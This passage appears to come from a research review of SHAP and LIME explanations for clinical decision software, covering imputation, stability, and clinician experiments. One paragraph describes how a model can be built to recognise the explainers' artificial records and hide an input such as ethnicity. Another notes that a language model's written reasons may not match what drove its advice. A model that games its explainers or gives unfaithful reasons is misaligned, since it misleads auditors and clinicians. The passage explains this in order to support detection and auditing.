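Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, used planted signals to study missing data. In one simulation, the outcome was one input minus another, plus random noise. They deleted up to 40% of the values in some of the inputs, filled the gaps in several ways, and compared the resulting SHAP importances with those from complete data. Filling gaps with the average distorted the importances most. A method that predicts each missing value from the other inputs, and does so many times over to reflect the uncertainty, stayed close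 to the complete-data results. Methods that filled each gap only once also made the importances look more certain than they were. (These were average importances across all records, so the errors for a single patient could be larger.)

Tests with planted signals can mislead because the model may not have learned the planted rule. If the model relies on a correlated input instead, a faithful method will report that input and fail the test. A less faithful method can pass, as conditional contributions partly did in the leukaemia experiment by giving credit to genes that the model had dropped. Writing the model by hand avoids this problem, but a handwritten model is usually much simpler than the one a hospital would use.

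A developer can also write a model that hides an input from LIME and SHAP, as Slack and colleagues showed in 2020. Both methods run the model on artificial records, which a model can be trained to distinguish from real ones. It can then use the hidden input for real people and a harmless one for the artificial records, so that the explanation lists only the harmless input. According to Sarpong and Commey, similar manipulation can produce almost any set of contributions with a negligible change in the prediction. A deletion test that uses similar artificial records could also miss the hidden input. Comparing predictions for real patients who differ only in that input is harder to evade.

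Research on deliberate deception shows that a supplier's chart can't prove that a model ignores ethnicity or insurance status, though such deception is probably rare in hospital software.

### Values that nobody measured

When software fills a gap in a patient's record with an imputed value, the explanation method treats that value like any other.

Take the earlier model that adds 0.01 to the risk for every thousand white cells per microlitre, with an average count of 7 thousand in the reference population. Suppose nobody has measured this patient's white count. The contribution then depends on how the software fills the gap:

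| White count used | Value (thousands) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the reference population | 7 | 0 |
| Estimate from temperature and C-reactive protein | 13 | +0.06 |
| Zero as a placeholder | 0 | −0.07 |
| Actual result the next morning | 5 | −0.02 |

The +0.06 comes entirely from the patient's temperature and C-reactive protein, although it looks like evidence from a blood test. Those two inputs may already have their own bars. The contribution changes sign when the result arrives the next morning. Even the contribution of 0 can mislead, because a doctor may think it means the count was normal.

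A display should print "not measured" beside the input, show the estimate separately, and show whether the advice depends on it. Suppose the patient's total risk is 13% with an estimated white count of 13, but plausible counts run from 5 to 15 and give risks from 5% to 15%. If the software recommends a broader drug at 10%, the most useful advice may be to order the blood count. The developer can also treat the estimate and the prediction as one calculation and explain them together. In this example, that would assign the 0.06 to temperature and C-reactive protein, which were measured.

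Some published models produce contributions from imputed values. *Early prediction of in-hospital acute brain injury following cardiac arrest* replaced missing values with the median and calculated SHAP values on the filled-in data. The white blood cell count ranked third of eight inputs.

Some models use the fact that a value is missing as an input. In the breast cancer study, LIME's top five inputs included "diabetes unknown" and "IMRT unknown" (IMRT is a radiotherapy technique) for more than 99% of patients. A doctor can do little with the information that a blank field drove the prediction, but a developer should want to know why it did.

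Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, compared several ways of filling in missing values and found that the one with the lowest prediction error did not necessarily give the most accurate Shapley values. They also warn against letting XGBoost handle missing values itself, without imputation, because this can seriously distort the Shapley values.

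Leaving out incomplete records can be worse. *Mission imputable* (Saha Roy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,337 hospital patients with COVID-19 in the United States, of whom only 317 had every laboratory result that the model used. Of these, 89% had gone to intensive care, compared with 32% of the whole group, because doctors order more tests for sicker patients. A model trained on the complete records relied heavily on carbon dioxide in the blood and a few inflammation markers. When the researchers included everyone and filled in the missing results, blood acidity and oxygen joined the leading inputs. The first model also looked more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.99 against about 0.90, but it was trained on a very unusual group of patients.

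Imputation can also hide an important input. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, merged clinical records with a telephone survey that had collected no blood tests. As a result, 71.7% of the training records had median values filled in for blood glucose and HbA1c, the two tests that define diabetes. They argue that this lowers the SHAP values of both tests as well as the model's accuracy. A chart from such a model could rank glucose low, even though measured glucose is highly informative.

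### Repeating the calculation

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much contributions estimated by random sampling change between runs. They kept the model and the person fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a new sample of 100 reference people. On a data set of 45,000 loan records, the top input for a neural network's predictions differed between two runs in 43% of comparisons. On a much smaller diabetes data set, the top input differed about 4% of the time.

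How stable the contributions appear depends heavily on the measure. When Hwang and colleagues looked at the overall distance between two sets of contributions, almost no pair of runs exceeded their benchmark for disagreement. But when several inputs have nearly equal contributions, a small change in those contributions is enough to change their order, and a chart that lists the top three makes this look like a change of reasons. Confident predictions did not guarantee stable rankings, and on the loan data they sometimes had less stable rankings than uncertain ones.

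Using the same few typical people as the reference every time makes the results much more repeatable, but they may differ consistently from the results with the full reference population. With one such shortcut on the loan data, the top three inputs differed from the full-reference answer by more than the benchmark in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. A larger random sample is a safer remedy. Hwang and colleagues' calculations took about ten seconds per person, so a hospital could run five for one patient in under a minute and display only the inputs that stay near the top. For tree-based models, exact TreeSHAP with a fixed reference population avoids the problem.

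The breast cancer study shows why stability alone is a poor goal. Two SHAP runs with different samples of 30 reference patients typically shared about six of their top ten inputs, while two LIME runs shared about eight. LIME was more stable but did worse in the deletion test. Part of its stability came from listing nearly the same inputs for every patient.

Retraining the model tests whether the contributions are stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* describes 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The order was unstable for 23% of the pairs of inputs, and for the worst pair it was close to a coin toss. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) describes a model refitted to resampled data from the Framingham heart study. The two blood pressure readings were the most important inputs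 in one version but ranked at the bottom in some others.

Faithful contributions should differ when the models do, so these changes aren't necessarily errors in the explanations. In *Before the Clinic*, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) recommend a "sanity check" in which the developer changes the model or its training data and confirms that the explanation changes too. But the retraining results undermine any claim about medicine based on these explanations. The statement "Blood pressure was the main reason for this estimate" can be true of the installed model but false of an equally accurate one that the same team could have trained.

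The training data can also change the scale of the contributions. In *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, LIME gave age a weight of 0.15 for one patient with lung cancer when the training data was balanced between people with and without the disease. With the original data, in which lung cancer was much rarer, the weight was 0.01. Some of this difference is probably because the second model gave everyone lower probabilities, which would shrink all the weights.

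The last kind of stability test slightly alters the patient's data. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, added small random noise to the inputs of random forest models for four public health data sets. LIME's contributions changed by a total of 0.04 to 0.07 on average, and SHAP's by about 0.01 or less. But they added noise to every field, including categorical ones, so a "yes" coded as 1 could become 1.01, a value no patient has. A more realistic test would change each laboratory result by its known measurement error and leave categories alone. Even then, a change in the contributions would be correct if the altered result crossed a split in one of the model's trees.

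### Comparing methods on the same patient

Krishna and colleagues asked 25 data scientists what they counted as a disagreement between two explanations, and built six measures from the answers. Four measures cover the top-ranked inputs in each explanation and give the share that appear in both, the share that also have the same rank, the share that also have the same sign, and the share that match in both rank and sign. The other two apply to any chosen set of inputs and measure how well the two rankings correlate and how many pairs of inputs are in the same order. None compares the sizes of the contributions, because 24 of the 25 data scientists thought sizes from different methods could not be compared.

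The team then compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, on data about criminal defendants, loans, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that used seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced opposing rankings for some defendants. On news articles, where every word is an input, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, when both divided each picture into the same few regions. Disagreement generally grew with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model.

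That was in 2022, and recent clinical studies give similarly mixed results. Qureshi and colleagues found average rank correlations between LIME and SHAP of 0.66 for early diabetes, 0.46 for caesarean sections, 0.16 for breast cancer and 0.08 for diabetic eye disease. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, the two methods shared between one and four of their top five inputs, depending on the model and the stage of disease. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, they agreed completely on the top three inputs, which were the heart's pumping capacity, diabetes and age. Agreement is probably easier when a few inputs strongly affect the prediction.

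Disagreement is a reason to investigate, and sometimes the cause is easy to find. For diabetic eye disease, Qureshi and colleagues also checked whether LIME's simple approximation predicted the same class as the model. It did so for only 54% of patients, so LIME's explanations were based on an approximation that matched the model poorly. SHAP's contributions added up to the model's output almost perfectly in all four data sets, but the method guarantees this, so it is not evidence in SHAP's favour.

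In other cases, both methods are right but measure different things. Kishore and Navaneethan found that high blood pressure ranked first of 12 inputs by SHAP and last by permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy a model loses when an input's values are shuffled among patients. They suggest that the model could recover most of the lost information from related inputs, such as high cholesterol.

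Agreement between LIME and SHAP is limited evidence that their results are faithful, because both run the model on altered patient data and can share an error. Two methods can also agree about how a model works when the model itself is bad. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* cites a comparison of models that predict death in intensive care, in which the SHAP rankings often differed between models and in several cases conflicted with medical knowledge.

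### When a language model gives the advice

For a language model that reads a description of the patient, the inputs are words. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests a small language model by deleting words from its input, on tasks that include emergency triage. LIME and two SHAP methods identified influential words better than random choice or removing one word at a time. On the triage cases, keeping only the most influential words gave a higher predicted probability than the full description did, because neutral sentences had lowered the model's certainty. A doctor who writes longer notes could therefore get a less confident answer about the same patient.

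These tests cover contributions calculated for words, not the reasons a language model writes in sentences. Those reasons are also output from the model and may not match what determined its advice. A developer can test them by changing one fact and asking again. If deleting the past resistant culture changes the recommended drug, but the original reasons never mentioned the culture, the reasons left out a decisive fact. If the reasons relied on the culture and deleting it doesn't change the drug, they may have cited a fact that didn't matter, or something else in the notes may have led to the same advice. The developer should run each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

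Some software uses a language model only to turn calculated contributions into sentences. These sentences are easier to check because the correct content is known. Each should name an input that is on the chart, give the right direction, say if the value was estimated, and add no causes. "Recent antibiotics raised the estimate by 15 points" is a fair reading of a contribution of +0.15, but "recent antibiotics made the infection resistant" is a medical claim that the calculation can't support.

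### What a hospital could ask a supplier to report

Bakumenko and colleagues recommend testing explanations for faithfulness and stability, and models for their handling of missing data, before clinical evaluation begins. A hospital that is considering a product could ask for:

- the explanation method, its reference population, its scale and how it fills in hidden inputs
- the results of a deletion test beside those for a random order, with an account of how the test avoided impossible patients
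- the results of a test with a known driving input, and a comparison of real patients for any input that the model is supposed to ignore
- how often the top input and the top three change when the software repeats the calculation for the same patient, and when the developer retrains the model
- how often each displayed input is missing in practice, how the display marks estimated values, and how often the advice changes across plausible values
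- the leading inputs at more than one hospital, because, as Sardar and colleagues warn, complex resistance models can learn the habits of a laboratory or region
- for written reasons, how often they mention a fact whose removal changes the advice

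## Experiments on whether contributions change what clinicians prescribe

Even faithful, stable contributions may not change what clinicians prescribe. Researchers usually test this with vignette studies, in which clinicians make decisions about written or on-screen patient cases. The main antibiotic experiment didn't compare the same advice with and without contributions, so this section also draws on studies of doctors setting drip rates, ordering blood or estimating survival.

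### Switching to tablets

In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025), Bolton's team tested its switching model on 42 UK clinicians from 23 hospitals. Twenty-six were consultants and 14 specialised in infectious diseases. Each clinician read 12 cases of patients on intravenous antibiotics and decided whether each patient could switch to tablets. For some cases, they had only the patient's data and a decision aid with the UK switching criteria. For the others, they also had two recommendations, one from the model and one from software that applied the guideline.

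With and without the software, clinicians made similar decisions in most cases and took about two and a half minutes per case. The clearest difference came in a case where both recommendations were against switching, as the real patient's doctors had also decided. Most clinicians without the software chose to switch this patient, while most with it did not.

The abstract gives an odds ratio of 0.13 for the shift towards not switching, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.50. These numbers fit a single case. An odds ratio calculated from all 504 decisions would have a much narrower interval. Suppose 15 of 21 clinicians switched the patient without the software and 5 of 21 did so with it. The odds of switching were then 15/6, or 2.5, without the software and 5/16, or 0.31, with it. This gives an odds ratio of 0.125, and the confidence interval and both p-values also come out exactly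 as published.

A difference in one of 12 cases is weak evidence. Even if the software had no effect, there was about a 6% chance that at least one case would show a difference this large.

CAMO-Net connects the direction of the shift with the culture of caution that participants described in interviews. Not switching was probably right for this patient, but the usual problem in England is that patients stay on a drip too long. If clinicians follow such a system mainly when it recommends waiting, it could add to the delays it was meant to reduce.

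In the display that Bolton and colleagues designed for the model, a traffic light shows whether a switch looks suitable on each day of the patient's stay. Clinicians who want an explanation can open separate pages with a short text, a table of similar past patients, the contribution of each input, and the system's limitations. The table shows how much each past patient mattered to the explanation and whether the model was right about that patient. The contributions come from SimplEx, a method that describes a patient as a mixture of past ones, so they are not Shapley values.

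Clinicians opened the model's explanations in 9% of the cases where they could. If half of the 504 decisions came with the software, they opened explanations in about 23 cases. Just over half of the clinicians, at least 22 people, opened an explanation at least once, so almost none of them can have done so in more than one case. When clinicians opened an explanation, they spent about a quarter of their time on the case reading it.

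The figure may be even lower on a busy ward. The team recruited through personal contacts and the British Infection Association's mailing list, and people who volunteer for a study of AI advice are probably more curious about it than their colleagues. The experiment also can't show whether the explanations changed the minds of those who read them, because every group that received the advice could also see an explanation.

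### Drip rates in intensive care

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) did include that comparison. The researchers asked 86 intensive care doctors to set doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. The advice came from the AI Clinician, a system that sorts patients into 750 groups by their measurements and recommends doses for each group.

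Each doctor had four practice cases and then 12 real ones, which covered four conditions. In the baseline condition, the doctor saw only the patient's data. In the others, the screen also showed the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's doses, or the AI Clinician's doses with a list of five leading inputs. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the team could measure how far the doses shifted from the baseline:

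| Extra information | Shift in fluid dose (ml/h) | Shift in vasopressor dose (micrograms/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI doses and leading inputs | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI doses had a statistically significant effect for both drugs, with or without the list. The experiment found no additional effect from the list. Doctors took about 80 seconds per case in every condition.

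The shifts ignore direction, so a dose 50 ml/h below the baseline counted the same as one 50 ml/h above it. Ordinary differences between doctors would therefore produce a shift even if nobody read the advice. The 70 ml/h shift for other doctors' doses was not statistically significant, which suggests that much of the 90 and 85 ml/h shifts is this kind of variation. It could easily hide a small effect of the list.

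The list was also a poor test of contributions. It ranked inputs by how close the patient's values were to the average of the patient's group, which measures how typical the patient is rather than what drove the recommendation. A temperature almost equal to the group average would rank near the top even if temperature had little to do with the recommended dose. Several doctors commented that the listed inputs didn't seem physiologically plausible. The result is good evidence that this list didn't help, but weak evidence about whether a faithful chart of Shapley values would.

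Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and a doctor's rating did not predict how closely that doctor followed the explained advice. Enthusiasm for AI and years of experience predicted almost nothing either. Developers therefore can't find out whether explanations changed what doctors prescribed by asking them whether the explanations helped.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) found a similar result with the same AI Clinician in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. They asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding on treatment for real patients' cases. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in their decisions and raised their opinion of the system, but didn't appear to change how often they agreed with it. The recordings also showed that sorting responses into agreement and disagreement was too crude. Some clinicians ignored every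 recommendation and some relied on the system for part of every decision, but others negotiated by following one part of a recommendation and changing or delaying the rest.

### Weight of advice

A measure called weight of advice can capture this kind of partial movement. The clinician answers first, sees the advice, and then answers again:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{first answer} - \text{final answer}}{\text{first answer} - \text{advice}}$$

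Suppose a doctor plans to order 2 units of blood for an operation, and the software recommends 6. If the doctor then orders 5, the weight of advice is (2 − 5)/(2 − 6) = 0.75. It would be 0 if the doctor still ordered 2, and 1 if the doctor ordered 6.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains why measuring how far an answer moves toward the advice is better than checking whether the final answer is close to it. If the software recommends 6 units and a doctor orders 5, the doctor may have raised the order from 2 after seeing the advice, or may have intended to order 5 all along. The final order is equally close to the recommendation in both cases, but the advice changed the order only in the first.

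For comparison, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave general practitioners real advice from a validated cancer risk calculator. On average, the doctors weighted the algorithm's advice and their own judgement equally, at about 0.5 each.

The measure can't be calculated when a doctor's first answer already matches the advice. It is also coarse for small whole numbers, since a doctor who is one unit away from the advice can only keep their answer or accept the advice completely. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to switch to tablets, it is always 0 or 1.

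### Ordering blood before surgery

The best evidence that an explanation can change clinicians' decisions comes from *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025). The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations. They decided on each case before and after seeing the software's advice, which came in three forms: the result only, the result with SHAP contributions, and the result with SHAP contributions and a clinical explanation. The researchers varied the order of the three forms to balance out practice effects.

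The average weight of advice rose from roughly 0.5 with the result only to 0.6 with SHAP and 0.7 with the clinical explanation as well. It varied with seniority:

| Clinicians | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows (training in a specialty) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents (junior doctors) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

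Senior doctors gave the result much less weight than the others did when it came without an explanation, and explanations influenced them the most. With the fullest display, they gave the advice about as much weight as the residents did. The differences among the fellows were not statistically significant, but only nine fellows took part.

Specialty made a difference too. Emergency doctors went from 0.43 with the result only to 0.69 with SHAP and 0.83 with the clinical explanation. Doctors in surgical departments went from 0.48 to 0.50 and then 0.58, not a significant change. Surgeons may already have had firm views because they order blood for their own operations. However, the groups are small, and the study was not designed to explain differences between departments.

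The study's main conclusion is that clinicians accepted the advice more readily with the clinical explanation than with either of the other displays. No group saw the clinical explanation without the SHAP chart, so the text might have worked equally well alone. If so, a supplier could leave out the chart, or keep it for developers and auditors.

SHAP can show that a low haemoglobin raised the predicted need for blood, but a clinical explanation gives a medical reason for the order by explaining why a patient with low haemoglobin tolerates bleeding badly. Doctors find medical reasons persuasive whether or not the model used anything like them, so a doctor who reads the explanation is responding partly to the model and partly to whoever wrote the text.

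Weight of advice treats every move towards the software's recommendation as equally good, even when the recommendation is wrong. In the earlier example, if 2 units was the correct order, the doctor who went up to 5 made a worse decision and still scored 0.75. The study's outcomes were acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, and its abstract doesn't mention any deliberately wrong advice. Higher acceptance of correct advice could mean that clinicians judged it better, but it could equally mean that they would accept anything that came with a well-written reason.

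### Estimating survival under time pressure

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, also used weight of advice but found no benefit from an explanation. They gave 32 doctors in Vienna the paper records of 59 critically ill patients and four hours to assess them. For each patient, the doctor estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw an estimate from one of two supposed AI systems, and estimated again. The doctor then chose between intensive care and palliative care, assuming that the pandemic had made beds scarce.

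Both systems gave the same estimate for a given patient, and the only difference was that one added a chart of influential factors. The median weight of advice was 0.35 without the chart and 0.31 with it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The team had planned the experiment to detect a difference of 0.2, so it could have missed a smaller one.

The chart mixed factors from a real COVID-19 risk score with fictional ones, and the researchers generated all of its values at random. The experiment therefore tested whether the appearance of an explanation makes doctors follow advice more, and it found that it didn't. But a doctor who compared the chart with the patient's notes would have had good reason to distrust it, and some participants did question its factors. Accurate contributions might have influenced doctors more.

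The doctors still seem to have trusted the system with the chart more. When Laxar and colleagues contacted them months later, those who remembered the two systems gave a median trust score of 7 out of 10 to the one with the chart and 4 to the one without. Memories that old are not very reliable, but the result fits other evidence that an explanation can increase clinicians' trust in a system without changing their decisions. But the effect on trust is inconsistent. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding explanations to a model's output did not significantly change clinicians' trust, satisfaction or understanding.

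The averages also combine two very different reactions. In 30% of cases, the doctor didn't move toward the advice at all. In the rest, the median weight was 0.5, which is a move halfway to the software's estimate. A display could raise the average by getting doctors to consider advice they would otherwise ignore, or by getting those who would have moved halfway to accept it completely. The second is riskier, because a doctor who moves only halfway still limits the damage from a bad estimate. With the clinical explanation in the blood study, the average was about 0.7, so many clinicians must have moved well past halfway.

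The advice typically moved a doctor's estimate of survival by only 4 percentage points, but even that could affect the choice of care. Doctors were equally likely to choose intensive or palliative care when they put survival at about 51%. In the team's statistical model, a doctor whose estimate is 4 points higher has a 64% chance of choosing intensive care.

### Why the results differ

| Decision | How clinicians saw the explanation | What it contained | What the researchers measured | Effect of adding the explanation |
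|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to tablets | On optional pages | Text, similar patients and contributions | Yes-or-no choice | Not tested separately |
| Fluid and vasopressor doses | Beside the advice | Five inputs close to the group average | Change in dose, in either direction | None detected |
| Blood before surgery | With the advice | SHAP, with or without a clinical explanation | Weight of advice | Higher, most clearly with the clinical explanation |
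| Chance of survival | Beside the advice | Chart with random values | Weight of advice | None detected |

An optional explanation can only affect the clinicians who open it. If reading one raised the weight of advice by 0.2, a large effect, but clinicians read it in only 9% of cases, the average would rise by less than 0.02, which no study of this size could detect. An experiment can avoid this problem by showing the explanation beside the advice. In a hospital, however, every doctor would then have to skip over it every time they didn't want it, and the switching results suggest that most would prefer not to.

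The content of the explanation probably matters more. In the fluid and survival experiments, which found no effect, the explanation was a poor guide to what had determined the advice. The blood study used real SHAP values, and the weight of advice rose somewhat with the chart alone. This is a reason not to conclude from the other two experiments that contributions never influence doctors, but it comes from one study, whose clearest result is about the clinical text.

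The tasks also differ. Nobody knows the ideal drip rate for a particular patient with sepsis, and doctors disagree widely about it even without software, so a small effect is hard to see. The blood and survival experiments reduced this problem by comparing each doctor's final answer with their first. But on the ward, doctors rarely have to commit to an answer before they see a recommendation. Some may defend their first answer, while others may take the second question as a hint to change it.

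None of the four experiments isolates the effect of contributions on an antibiotic decision. Researchers could come closest by repeating the switching study with three displays, all visible without a click: the advice alone, the advice with contributions, and the advice with a clinical explanation but no contributions. They would also have to decide in advance which patients should switch, because otherwise they would again measure only whether clinicians followed the advice.

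### Measuring the decision instead of the agreement

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice of outcome can matter. The study measured the quality of each decision, though it didn't test contributions. Five experienced intensive care specialists, who had not seen the software's advice, rated every possible treatment for six difficult sepsis cases. The team then asked 228 US critical care doctors to choose treatments and counted how often the doctors picked one with the top rating.

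The team randomly assigned each doctor to one of three types of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Each doctor also decided one randomly chosen case without advice. The doctors picked a top-rated treatment in 47.1% of those decisions.

| Advice | Best treatment chosen | If doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
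| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No type of advice was significantly better than no advice. The single recommendation came close, and it was significantly better than the list of options to avoid. The researchers had expected the less direct formats to leave doctors more room to think for themselves. But some participants found several conflicting options confusing, and many of those who saw options to avoid said they would rather know what to do.

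The single recommendation was usually not the best treatment for these cases, and the doctors usually didn't follow it. They chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when doctors had no advice. Poor advice raised this share about as much as good advice did. Many doctors modified poor advice, which seems to have protected them. For example, they kept the recommended fluids but changed the vasopressor. Plans close to the recommendation in this way were far more often among the best treatments than plans that differed from it more.

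A study that counted only agreement would have classed most of these decisions as failures of the software, and the doctors who copied a poor plan exactly would have scored highest on weight of advice. Several participants said the advice had made them think harder about the patient. If contributions help in the same way, by giving a doctor a reason to look again at an old culture result or a missing blood test, prescriptions could improve without any increase in agreement.

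## Experiments on whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

An explanation that makes doctors follow software more closely does harm whenever the software is wrong. Supporters of showing contributions hope that doctors who can see which inputs mattered will be able to tell when the advice is faulty. This would reduce over-reliance, which means following wrong advice when one's own judgement would have been better.

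### When a list of inputs can expose a mistake

A chart can expose a mistake that shows up as an odd input, such as another patient's culture result. But a model can also get the risk wrong from sensible inputs, or lack the fact that should have settled the choice. If a patient's penicillin allergy is recorded only in a typed note, a model that uses only coded fields can recommend piperacillin/tazobactam, which contains a penicillin, and show a chart full of sensible reasons. The allergy has no bar because it had no effect on the output. A fixed warning that the model does not account for allergies would help more than any bar on the chart.

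An invented example shows how much a chart could help. Of 100 recommendations, 20 are wrong. The top input on the chart looks odd for 6 of the wrong recommendations and 4 of the right ones, so a doctor who rejects all ten avoids six mistakes but loses four good suggestions. The other 90 charts look sensible, but 14 of those recommendations are also wrong. A sensible-looking chart should therefore raise her trust in the advice only from 80% to 84%. If it raises her trust much further, the harm from accepting wrong recommendations she would otherwise have caught could outweigh the benefit of rejecting the ten.

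Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, surveyed experiments on AI advice with explanations. According to *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), Fok and Weld found explanations mostly failed to make people and AI together better than either alone, unless the explanation helped people verify the answer. Showing how much an input contributed to a recommendation lets a doctor verify that the input is correct and relevant, but usually not that the recommendation is right.

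### Choosing an antidepressant

Doctors who prescribe antidepressants, like those who prescribe antibiotics, often have to choose among many drugs without knowing which will work. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, gave 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, 17 written cases each. Five cases came without advice and 12 came with a recommendation, which was wrong in one of every three cases. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0), and a clinician's score was the rating of the drug they picked.

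Some recommendations came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. Others came with prescribing rules written by two specialists, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. There was also a placebo explanation, which said only that the recommendations were based on the patient's diagnosis codes.

| Explanation | Average score, correct recommendation | Average score, wrong recommendation |
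|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts about the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The clinicians scored 0.357 without any advice. They scored lowest, at 0.262, when they saw a wrong recommendation with the four facts, and this was the only explanation with a statistically significant drop from 0.357. But that drop combines the effects of the wrong advice and the explanation. The clinicians scored 0.298 with the wrong recommendation alone, so the explanation's own effect is the drop from 0.298 to 0.262, which was not significant. If we treat these two averages as independent, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 0.10 to a rise of 0.03.

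The study suggests that listing inputs doesn't protect clinicians much from wrong advice. It doesn't prove that the list makes wrong advice more dangerous, as people sometimes conclude. The recommendations were also simulated, so the four facts had not actually driven them.

The prescribing rules had the best score with wrong advice, though again the difference was not significant. Rules could plausibly work better because a doctor can check a drug against them. For example, one wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs. A doctor could spot that error from a rule about heart disease, but seeing "heart disease" in a list of inputs would not reveal it and might even suggest that the software had taken the condition into account.

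The clinicians didn't seem to notice when advice had misled them. Their confidence was almost the same with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice, and they rated wrong recommendations only slightly less helpful than correct ones, at 3.40 against 3.52 out of 5. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity, but they picked slightly worse drugs overall. Two thirds of the recommendations were correct, so ignoring nearly all of them was also a mistake.

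### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic setting, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive care doctors assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor. They then saw a recommendation, chose again, and said whether they would stop the software from giving its dose automatically. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe (extreme overdoses or underdoses), such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure.

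The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe advice also includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion. There were twice as many safe recommendations as unsafe ones, so about 44 of the 107 that the doctors stopped were safe. The researchers deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme, and they acknowledge that the results may therefore overstate how often doctors would stop bad advice.

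Every recommendation came with explanations, so these figures can't show whether the explanations helped. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) looked for indirect evidence in eye-tracking data from the 19 doctors whose glasses had worked. The screen showed four explanations at once: the five leading inputs, the predicted change in the risk of death, the recommended dose's advantage over the alternatives, and the most influential past examples. If doctors used the explanations to work out what was wrong with a recommendation, they should have looked at them more when the recommendation was unsafe.

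The doctors looked more at the screen as a whole when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on something) compared with 704 for safe advice. Most of the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice. This increase of about a quarter was not statistically significant, but Nagendran and colleagues caution that 19 doctors were too few to rule out a real effect.

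The list of inputs drew the least attention relative to its size. Doctors looked at it 3.3 times as often as chance would predict, compared with 6.1 times for the past examples, even though they rated the examples the least useful of the four. As in the earlier drip-rate experiment, the doctors' ratings were a poor guide to their behaviour.

The doctors also didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice. They had already assessed the patient and chosen a dose, so they could probably see that the software's dose was dangerous without investigating why. Clinicians in the antibiotic switching experiment also ignored incorrect advice, although they rarely opened an explanation. If doctors can catch obvious mistakes unaided, any benefit from explanations would have to come from helping them catch subtler ones.

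### Pictures and written reasons

Most other experiments with wrong advice tested diagnosis and used images or text as explanations instead of input contributions. They are therefore less direct evidence about contribution charts, but some tested the situations in which a chart should succeed or fail.

In a study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested a situation that should favour explanations, in which the explanation openly shows that the model is using the wrong information. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, advice from a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations that highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, didn't help clinicians recover from the drop. This is a serious problem for the hypothesis that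 explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice. A chart of contributions might do somewhat better, because it would name an input such as "age" instead of leaving the doctor to interpret a highlighted patch of bone.

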